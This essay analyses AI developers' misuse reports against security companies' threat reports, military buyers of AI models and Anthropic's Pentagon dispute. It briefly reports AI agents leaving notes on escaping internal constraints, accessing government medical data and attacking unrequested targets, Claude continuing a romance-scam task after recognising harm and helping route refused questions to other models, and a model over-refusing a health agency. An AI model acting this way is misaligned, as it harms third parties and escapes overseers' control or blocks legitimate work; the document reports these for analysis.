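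The best evidence would be the incidents that developers do not publish, and a few have come out. Platformer relays a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the matter, that an OpenAI agent had left notes explaining how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. Jackson says that OpenAI apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. A company that thought such stories sold its models would have had little reason to wait. The delay also suggests that published reports are an incomplete sample, and perhaps a flattering one. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. These groups could help settle the question if developers let them count the incidents in internal records and compare the total with the number the public has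 heard about.

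## Security companies' threat reports and AI developers' misuse reports

Security companies were publishing free, alarming accounts of hackers long before AI developers began to. A threat report is a security company's published account of attackers and their methods. A misuse report is an AI developer's account of how criminals or states used its models and how the developer responded. Researchers have shown how threat reports attract customers and what they leave out, and some of these findings also apply to misuse reports.

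### How a threat report sells

A business that buys protection against hackers can't easily tell a good supplier from a bad one. If nobody breaks in for a year, the supplier may have stopped the attackers, or there may not have been any. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue in *A tale of two cybers* that security companies therefore advertise indirectly. A detailed report on a dramatic intrusion shows that the company's staff could find the attackers and analyze their tools, and readers infer that the company could protect them. The report may also frighten readers who had never thought of themselves as targets.

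The company gives the report away to help sell fuller reports to subscribers and protection to individual customers. People in the industry admit this. Maschmeyer and colleagues quote Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the security company Kaspersky, who called the intended result "a PR-coup" that would win subscribers and the industry's respect.

### Mandiant's report on APT1

On 19 February 2013 Mandiant, an American company that investigated computer break-ins, published the best-known threat report, *APT1* (2013). APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled group that stays inside a victim's network for a long time. The report accused a unit of the Chinese army of stealing secrets from businesses. In the announcement, *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, Mcwhorter (2013) put the number of victims since 2006 at 141.

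Mandiant had been more cautious three years earlier, when it wrote that nobody could determine how far the Chinese government was involved. In a passage reproduced in Lawfare's *Mandiant Report on "APT1"*, the company said it had changed its mind because of evidence from "hundreds of investigations". That was a good reason to revise the assessment, and citing it also showed potential customers how much experience Mandiant had.

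The main text ran to about 60 pages, including a chapter on the identities of individual hackers. Mandiant also released more than 3,000 indicators, which are traces of an attack that defenders can look for in their own networks, such as internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files. According to an extract on the blog Carolina Naturally (2013), Mandiant said readers could search for them with "our free tools and our commercial products".

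The New York Times, which had hired Mandiant a few months earlier to investigate a break-in by Chinese hackers, put the story on its front page. Virus Bulletin's *Hundreds of APTs linked to Chinese Army department* (2013) noted that the report had come out a week before RSA, the industry's main annual conference, but said it was far too detailed to dismiss as a publicity exercise.

At the end of 2013 FireEye, a larger security company, bought Mandiant for about $1 billion. The report had made Mandiant famous outside its own industry, which probably raised the price. But FireEye was also paying for skilled investigators and a list of large clients, and nobody knows how much less it would have paid without the report.

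Mandiant's main accusation has held up well. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of the same army unit with hacking American companies. China denied the charges and the case has not come to trial, but prosecutors probably would not have named individual officers on the basis of a marketing document. Other organisations had also been following the group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* lists six other names for it, including Comment Crew and Comment Panda.

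The report was useful to people who weren't Mandiant customers. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works mainly for the US government, published *APT1 Report Conversion to STIX*, which put the material into a standard format that many security programs can read. Similarly, FireEye's 2014 report described spying by APT28, a Russian group, four years before American prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence with hacking the Democratic Party.

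### The victims that threat reports leave out

Accurate reports can still give a misleading overall picture if companies choose their cases for publicity. Maschmeyer and colleagues collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres. They expected companies to prefer attacks with a novel technique, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker. They therefore expected charities, activists and journalists to get little attention, because these groups cannot afford expensive protection and attackers can often reach them with simple tricks.

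Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed an attack on such civil society groups, and 22 (about 4%) made one their main subject. The companies were also selective about which attackers they reported. They attributed 40 of the attacks on civil society to particular states, and 35 of those to China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres attributed more attacks to other governments, such as Ethiopia and Mexico, than to those three combined.

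These figures don't prove that marketing caused the gap. A security company mostly sees attacks on its own customers, so it would publish little about activists even if it had no interest in publicity. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the independent centres are also a biased comparison, because these centres look for attacks on civil society. Deibert directs one of them, Citizen Lab.

The reports on APT28 are stronger evidence, because companies knew that this group attacked civil society. SecureWorks found in 2016 that activists, journalists and similar groups made up 36% of the targets in one APT28 campaign, second only to the military. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two made it a priority. Companies seem to have left out some victims they could see, although each report may have been accurate about the victims it described.

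### How one answer can add $10 billion

Warnings about hackers often include an estimate of the cost of cybercrime, and many of these estimates come from surveys. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, by Florêncio and Herley, explains why such surveys tend to overestimate the total. Most people lose nothing, a few lose a little and a very few lose a great deal, so the total depends on a handful of unchecked answers.

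Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people to estimate losses in a country of 200 million. Each dollar a respondent reports losing adds $200,000 to the national estimate. If 19 people report losing $500 each, the estimate is 19 × $500 × 200,000 = $1.9 billion. If another respondent claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $10 billion, which is 84% of the new $11.9 billion estimate.

Underreporting can't make up for this, because nobody can report a loss below zero. A victim who forgets a $500 loss lowers the estimate by only $100 million, so it would take 100 such victims to cancel out one invented claim of $50,000.

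In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed almost 5,000 people about identity theft and discarded two answers that did not seem to describe identity theft. Including them would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total. The FTC had nothing to sell, so survey estimates can be inflated even without a commercial motive. But a security company can choose which estimate to quote. Florêncio and Herley found estimates ranging from $560 million to $1 trillion within about two years, though they did not all measure the same thing.

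The British government had a similar problem in 2011, when it published an estimate that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year. Detica, part of the defence contractor BAE, produced the estimate, and £21 billion of it was losses to companies, supposedly from spying and stolen business secrets. Experts and the press largely disbelieved it, and the Ministry of Defence's chief scientist asked a group of academics for better figures.

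*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 paper by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, estimated the cost of each kind of crime separately. Tax and welfare fraud, which now mostly happens online, cost the typical citizen a few hundred pounds a year. Payment card fraud and similar crimes cost a few pounds, and crimes that exist only because of computers cost tens of pence. Defences against these computer-only crimes cost perhaps ten times what the criminals earned. In 2010, for example, the owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam made about $2.7 million from it, while the world spent more than $1 billion preventing spam.

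Anderson and colleagues concluded that countries should spend less on products such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals. They reached much the same conclusion in a 2019 update, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, although they found that about half of all property crime had moved online. They were not neutral either, since *Debunking cybercrime myths*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the first paper, accuses governments and defence contractors of "scaremongering".

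Their figures are far better than Detica's, but they do not show that the defences were wasted, because spam might have earned criminals much more if nobody had filtered it. Low losses from ordinary computer crime are also weak evidence about espionage like APT1's, which is harder to measure because the victim still has the stolen documents and may never notice the theft.

### What AI developers disclose about misuse

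The main AI developers now publish misuse reports. In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed hackers were using its Gemini models to work faster but had not gained novel abilities from them. OpenAI has likewise described attackers who mostly added AI to methods they already used. A company that wanted its models to sound fearsome would be unlikely to make such modest claims.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group very likely sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations (Veiga). It said the model had carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but some researchers urged caution because outsiders had confirmed little of the report (AI CERTs).

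On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a much longer report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, about activity since the previous December. It runs to more than 140 pages and covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biology, fraud and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In one case, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence used Claude to plan attacks, steal email and rewrite its malicious software whenever security products detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

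In another case, a French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. Anthropic wrote that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. CyberScoop, a security news site, opened its article with this claim, writing that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals.

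Anthropic also disclosed incidents that made its safeguards look weak. In May it banned a service that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for sending other companies' models the questions that Claude would refuse. In a separate case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. This took about an hour, and Anthropic's filters did not block it.

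A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personalities on dating apps. They talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude continued.

Some of the findings were undramatic. Anthropic wrote that none of the hacking operations relied on an entirely new technique and that most of the propaganda it found reached few real people. A French advertising agency, for example, published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites and attracted little visible interest.

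### What outsiders can check

Anthropic published internet addresses, domain names and other indicators for many of the hacking and fraud cases, much as Mandiant had done. A company can search its records for these indicators to check whether the attackers connected to its systems. Other organisations had seen parts of some operations. Microsoft had described the Russian group's attacks through hotel wifi in July, and a research group called All Eyes on Wagner had tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

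The indicators show that an attack took place, but not how much of the work Claude did. Only Anthropic has the conversations that would show this. APT1 was easier to check, because several security companies could follow the same hackers and notice if Mandiant had exaggerated. A rival developer could confirm part of an Anthropic report only when the attackers had used its models too, as the dating app company did.

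How much the model helped is even harder to check. Anthropic says it tried to measure this uplift by looking at the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but nobody saw the same attackers try the same thing without AI. For example, Anthropic reports that criminals went from one stolen password-like token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. To judge how much the model sped them up, a reader would need to know how long similar criminals took without AI.

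The biological cases are the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries, partly because the people involved were working scientists who might come to harm. It said it was not claiming that the scientists had meant any harm, and that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat made worse by Claude.

News coverage dropped some of this caution. The Reuters report *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) opened by saying that Anthropic had broken up attempts to use Claude "to develop biological weapons". The Associated Press report *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) was closer to the original, describing research that "could have led to" such weapons. Both news agencies mentioned biology in their first sentence, although Anthropic gave it about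 ten pages, compared with 37 on hacking and 40 on influence operations (Anthropic).

Anthropic's choice of cases raises the same problem that Maschmeyer and colleagues found in threat reports. Anthropic said it had picked the most "notable and novel" activity rather than typical misuse, and novelty helps make a case good publicity. But unlike the security companies, it did not neglect weak victims. Influence operations and surveillance take up nearly half the report, and their targets include activists and dissidents.

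Statistics on misuse have a selection problem too. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking over the previous year or so. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the most striking finding is that 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to write malicious software or for similar work. The share among all malicious users may be different, because the analysis covers only those Anthropic caught. Suppose half of 1,000 malicious users write malicious software, and Anthropic catches 60% of those but only 30% of the rest. It would ban 300 of the first group and 150 of the second, so two-thirds of the banned users would have written malicious software, compared with half of all malicious users.

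### What a misuse report implies about the product

A reader of the September report could easily conclude that Claude is very good at difficult work. If one activist using Claude can do the job of a skilled team, a software company might hope that one of its programmers using Claude can too.

The chapter on distillation is the closest to ordinary advertising. Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of copying Claude, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July. It also wrote that Moonshot AI had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude within ten days and presented the answers to them as its Kimi model's. If this is true, a competitor thought Claude good enough to pass off as its own product, and was careless with its customers' private data. Both points would help Anthropic win business from Moonshot. The accusations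 are also serious, customers would want to know about them, and Anthropic would risk a lot by inventing them.

Anthropic wrote that, apart from one case of distillation, nobody in the report had misused its Fable or Mythos models. This makes its newest products sound safe as well as powerful, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about a quarter of the period. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American model, which it thought were less well protected. This is better evidence for Fable's safeguards, and it makes Anthropic's newest model look good at the expense of an older Anthropic model.

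The report supports some of Anthropic's business policies too. It concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological skills is through programmes for trusted users, which Anthropic had already begun to set up. It also argues for keeping some records of what customers do. About a week earlier, Anthropic had dropped its 30-day rule because of complaints. Anthropic may well be right on both points, but it had already taken a position on them before the report.

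Ortutay notes that Anthropic published all this while planning to sell shares, and two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. The timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive, since Anthropic had published similar reports in March, August and November 2025.

### Selling the cure and supplying the tool

Mandiant could describe Chinese hackers without embarrassment because it had not given them their tools. Anthropic had supplied the tool in every case it described, so describing each case also meant admitting that its safeguards had failed or had worked too late. A misuse report is therefore closer than a threat report to a statement against the company's own interest.

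The admission is less damaging than it looks, however. A model that misleads its user harms the customer, but the victim of misuse is usually somebody else, as when a spy uses Claude to steal from a Ukrainian drone manufacturer. A bank that uses Claude to write software has little reason to conclude from such a case that its own copy is faulty. Customers might worry more about the criminals who stole other customers' access keys and ran attacks at their expense. Anthropic said more than once that the thieves had taken these keys from customers and had never broken into its own systems. It was evidently more anxious to deny a breach than to hide the misuse of its models.

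A misuse report therefore probably does more harm to a developer's standing with governments than with customers. Officials who read that Russian spies used Claude at every stage of their operations may decide that Anthropic needs stricter rules, but they may also decide that the company is a valuable source of intelligence. Anthropic encouraged the second view by writing that AI companies will increasingly see threats that even governments cannot.

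The contrast with Mandiant is weaker when an AI developer also sells security. Google has owned Mandiant since 2022, so it now supplies both a model that hackers use and investigators their victims can hire. Mcwhorter's APT1 announcement is now on Google Cloud's website, below a link marked "Contact sales". Anthropic has Claude Security and Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has its own programme for defenders.

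An AI developer that also sells security products can increase demand for them by publishing a frightening account of AI-assisted hacking. It still has reasons to keep criminals from using its models, because it would face blame and regulation, and criminals who use stolen keys don't pay for their use. The more realistic danger is that, as security companies have done, it will write mostly about attacks that its own products could stop. It would then have less reason to publish cases where the best remedy was to sell a less capable model or sell to fewer people.

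Readers can check whether a report helps people who buy nothing from its publisher. MITRE could turn Mandiant's indicators into a free resource, and defenders can use Anthropic's lists of addresses and domain names in the same way. But Anthropic also detects attackers by watching what they ask Claude to do, and outside defenders can't copy that without access to the conversations.

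## Military and intelligence buyers

If findings of dangerous capabilities help to sell AI models to anyone, they should help to sell them to agencies that break into foreign networks. Such an agency would buy a model for its hacking skill, so it can use a published finding about that skill as a product specification. A bank that reads the same finding still has to guess how well the model would do the bank's own work.

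Governments want the most capable models, but their contracts are hard to connect to published findings of dangerous capabilities. The best-documented dispute between a developer and a military customer, Anthropic's with the Pentagon, was about how the Pentagon was allowed to use the model.

### What a military hacking unit can learn from a finding

AISI's Zero Energy test produced several results that a military hacking unit might want, including how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a hardened network without human help and how much each attempt cost. A commander could compare that cost with the pay of a specialist team.

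The test doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed the attack, because nobody was monitoring the network. A spy who sets off an alarm may reveal which country was responsible and lose access that took years to gain. A military or intelligence buyer would also want to know whether the model stays on its target, since an attack that spreads to a hospital in a neutral country could cause a diplomatic crisis. Such a buyer would worry about the break-ins of July 2026, when models attacked organisations nobody had asked them to attack.

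A serious military buyer would run its own tests. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the Pentagon's tests in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the department. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud companies give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. A published finding might persuade officials to arrange such a test, but they need not rely on the finding as a small investor would.

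An intelligence agency that attacks networks may want some software flaws to stay secret, because it can use them only until somebody fixes them, whereas an agency that defends networks wants software makers to fix every flaw. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities, an attacking agency could infer that the tool was valuable, but also that Project Glasswing would soon remove many of the flaws it might have used.

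Governments wanted Claude for military and intelligence work before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, though the announcement may have increased military demand for an AI that can hack. Lin records that American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon has used special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection.

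### Biological findings and defensive buyers

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its more than 180 members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, so they cannot lawfully buy a model to make them. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining it. Still, a government that meant to break the treaty would be unlikely to do so through an open contract with an American company. No comparable treaty forbids governments to hack each other.

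The Biological Weapons Convention allows protective research, so the lawful buyers are agencies that develop vaccines, watch for outbreaks or plan for attacks. A biological danger finding could interest them because a model that can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure could probably also help a vaccine researcher. The finding could also convince them that attacks will become easier, and they might then spend more on disease surveillance, protective equipment or checks on companies that make DNA to order. That spending might bring little revenue to the AI developer that published the finding, since none of these is an AI developer's main business.

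In the best-documented case of a health agency using Claude, the model was too cautious. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to let the agency use the model in a way that suited its expertise. Lin doesn't say what the staff had asked, but people who study dangerous germs are among the most likely to trigger a biology filter. If such a filter caused the refusals, a safeguard against biological weapons was blocking one of the few buyers with a good reason to ask about them.

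### Official access to Mythos

Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave government partners access. It also said it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. On 17 April Dario Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss "opportunities for collaboration". Lin treats all this, which comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, as undisputed. The government had the chance to contradict the declaration and did not.

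The briefings came before the public announcement, so Anthropic could reach these buyers without publishing anything. Publication could still have helped by worrying banks and legislators, who then pressed agencies to act. But a sales pitch to intelligence agencies would work well in private, and a developer that cared only about those sales might prefer not to alert foreign governments to what the agencies were getting.

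The evidence about what agencies did with the model is weaker. Lin cites news reports from April that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that the NSA and NASA had begun using it. Senator Mark Warner's comments about the NSA testing its own networks with Mythos support the claim about the NSA. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report, still unconfirmed, that the agency was using the model to attack and had about six Anthropic engineers working inside it. If the report is true, this is the clearest case of a government using a publicly reported dangerous capability.

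The NSA then lost some of its access because of the government's own export controls. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the interruption on 24 June. The agency was using the model to find software weaknesses at the time, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Russian state outlet RT and republished by the Baton Rouge Post as *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*. The NSA had reportedly pressed for export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. It apparently wanted to use Anthropic's most capable models and limit others' access to them.

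There is less evidence about allied governments. Britain's AISI had access to Mythos Preview, but as an evaluator. DiMolfetta also mentions a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that advanced AI could speed up both cyberattacks and defence. Allied agencies evidently took the capability seriously, but this doesn't show that they bought anything.

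Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading developers, both give selected users more hacking capability than the public gets. Anthropic has Project Glasswing and offers Mythos 5 to vetted partners. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, the month it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The programme loosens restrictions for people who verify their identity and do defensive work. A danger finding gives the developer a reason to withhold the skill from most customers, and the programme lets approved customers have it. This arrangement could be lucrative, but a developer that sincerely wanted defenders to have the skill first would also set it up this way. There are no public figures for what government agencies pay under either programme.

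### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on the department's internal AI platform. The department said Anthropic must first agree to "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude.

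Anthropic defended the ban on autonomous warfare by telling the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do such work reliably and that a mistake could be grave. A company trying to impress a military customer with the danger of its model would be unlikely to argue this. Anthropic's case against mass surveillance did rest on AI's power, since it said that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

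Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened in January 2026. On 3 January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeals ruling at length, reports that the episode made Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" term into all its AI contracts.

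Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude suppliers whose products might expose its systems to sabotage or spying. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining goods essential to national security, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

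Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

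### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under one of the laws. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos, a three-judge panel in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The panel was reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military was using Claude in that conflict, with Iran.

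Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It also offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach into models the Pentagon was already using. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them and had given it no fair chance to respond. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

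Officials were still divided a week later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had imposed the June export controls, told Axios that Anthropic was "back on the right side". Michael replied the next day that Anthropic remained a designated risk (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

On 25 September the Washington panel upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas read the broader 2018 law that applied there as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. He reasoned that Anthropic could do this because it shapes each new version of Claude through training and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about deception and sabotage, and that the majority had let the government threaten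 the next supplier with the same label. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings do not directly conflict.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

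### Limits on use and public criticism

The dispute did not arise from a finding of dangerous capabilities. The Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, and Hegseth signed the designation five weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. Michael based his four-page memorandum, the main justification for the designation, on Anthropic's contract terms, its ability to alter later models, its statements to the press and its question about the military operation.

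The two courts disagreed about which of these mattered most. The Washington panel pointed to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that all three judges, including Henderson, had already called that refusal the "impetus" for the designation in an order. Lin pointed to Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had accepted the two bans for about two years without complaint, and Michael's memorandum said that the risk rose as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

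Lin's account better explains why Michael was close to signing a contract with a company that Hegseth had just declared a security risk. But Anthropic had talked publicly about AI safety for years without losing government work, so the refusal was probably necessary too. Most likely, the refusal started the dispute and the publicity made the punishment harsher.

Lin's finding means that one kind of warning hurt Anthropic. In January Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" to prevent AI-enabled totalitarianism, and the government included it in its official record of the case. The essay warned about what governments might do with AI, so a government customer had reason to dislike it. A report that a model can break into networks doesn't criticise the customer.

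The Pentagon contract at stake was a small part of Anthropic's business. Awarded in July 2025, it was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. That was about a third of one percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in April 2026, which was $30 billion. Hegseth's order to contractors threatened far more revenue, because many large companies do some business with the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, which the company estimated could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The government's lawyers replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because her own order had suspended most of the measures by then.

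### Wanting the model and wanting control

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude and threatened both to ban it and to compel Anthropic to supply it. The threat to compel supply makes sense only if he thought Claude was valuable. This suggests that a government may be harder to refuse when a supplier's model is powerful, because the government has more to lose from a refusal.

The February dispute is only moderate evidence that perceived power makes a government want control. Hegseth's January instruction applied to every AI contract, so he would probably have made the same demand of a company with a weaker model. He also told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, which he would be less likely to say if he thought Anthropic's model was irreplaceable. The June export order is better evidence, because by then officials had been hearing for two months how dangerous Anthropic's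 newest models were.

Lin thought the government's talks about Mythos were inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own software. This is a strong point about sabotage, but a government can want a tool while distrusting the company that makes it. Such a government might pay well for a model but be a difficult customer, seeking its own copy, wider rights of use and a say over other customers.

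The Pentagon also judged caution differently from other customers, such as banks, which may pay extra for a supplier that seems careful. Katsas took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as quoted in the New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At a hearing in May, he also worried that the model was "unpredictable", although Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) points out that AI models generally are. Anthropic's warnings help to build a reputation for caution that may therefore lose it military business even as it attracts banks.

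### Contracts before and after major findings

If published findings brought in government contracts, we would expect the contracts to follow major findings and go mainly to the developers that published them. The table lists the main cases.

| Case | How well established | Connection with a published finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon begins using Claude Gov, March 2025 | Undisputed in court | None apparent, since it came before Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4 |
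| Pentagon agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, July 2025 | Undisputed in court | Two months after that warning, but rivals got agreements of the same size |
| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, February 2026 | Announced by OpenAI | Same month as its first High rating for cybersecurity, but hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic |
| Agencies' access to Mythos, spring 2026 | Undisputed in court, though not which agencies used it | Briefings came before publication |
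| NSA's use of Mythos for attacks, June 2026 | Unconfirmed report | Possible, but the NSA could test the model itself |

In summer 2025, the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreements with the same ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic had recently warned that Opus 4 might help people make biological weapons, while xAI had released Grok 4 only days earlier, without a system card. The equal ceilings suggest that the warning gave Anthropic no advantage over xAI. The comparison is rough, however, because a ceiling is only the most the department could spend, and the actual payments may have differed.

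When OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, the Pentagon had just excluded another supplier and wanted one that would accept its terms. The deal also followed OpenAI's first High rating for cybersecurity, but that timing is misleading, because the Pentagon's need for a new supplier is a much simpler explanation than the rating having helped to sell the model.

No public contract can be traced to a published danger finding. This is weaker evidence that such findings don't attract buyers than it would be for ordinary customers, because intelligence agencies keep many purchases secret and are unlikely to disclose what persuaded them to buy. The closest case is the agencies' access to Mythos. They wanted the model for the same skill that Anthropic had described as dangerous, but they had private briefings and could run their own tests, so the publication may have added little.

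Procurement records could provide better evidence. When an American agency awards an ordinary contract without competition, it must usually publish a written justification. Researchers could search these documents for references to system cards or AISI's tests, and for claims that only one company's model had the necessary hacking skill. Classified contracts and many agreements for military prototypes are exempt, so the search would miss some of the most relevant purchases.
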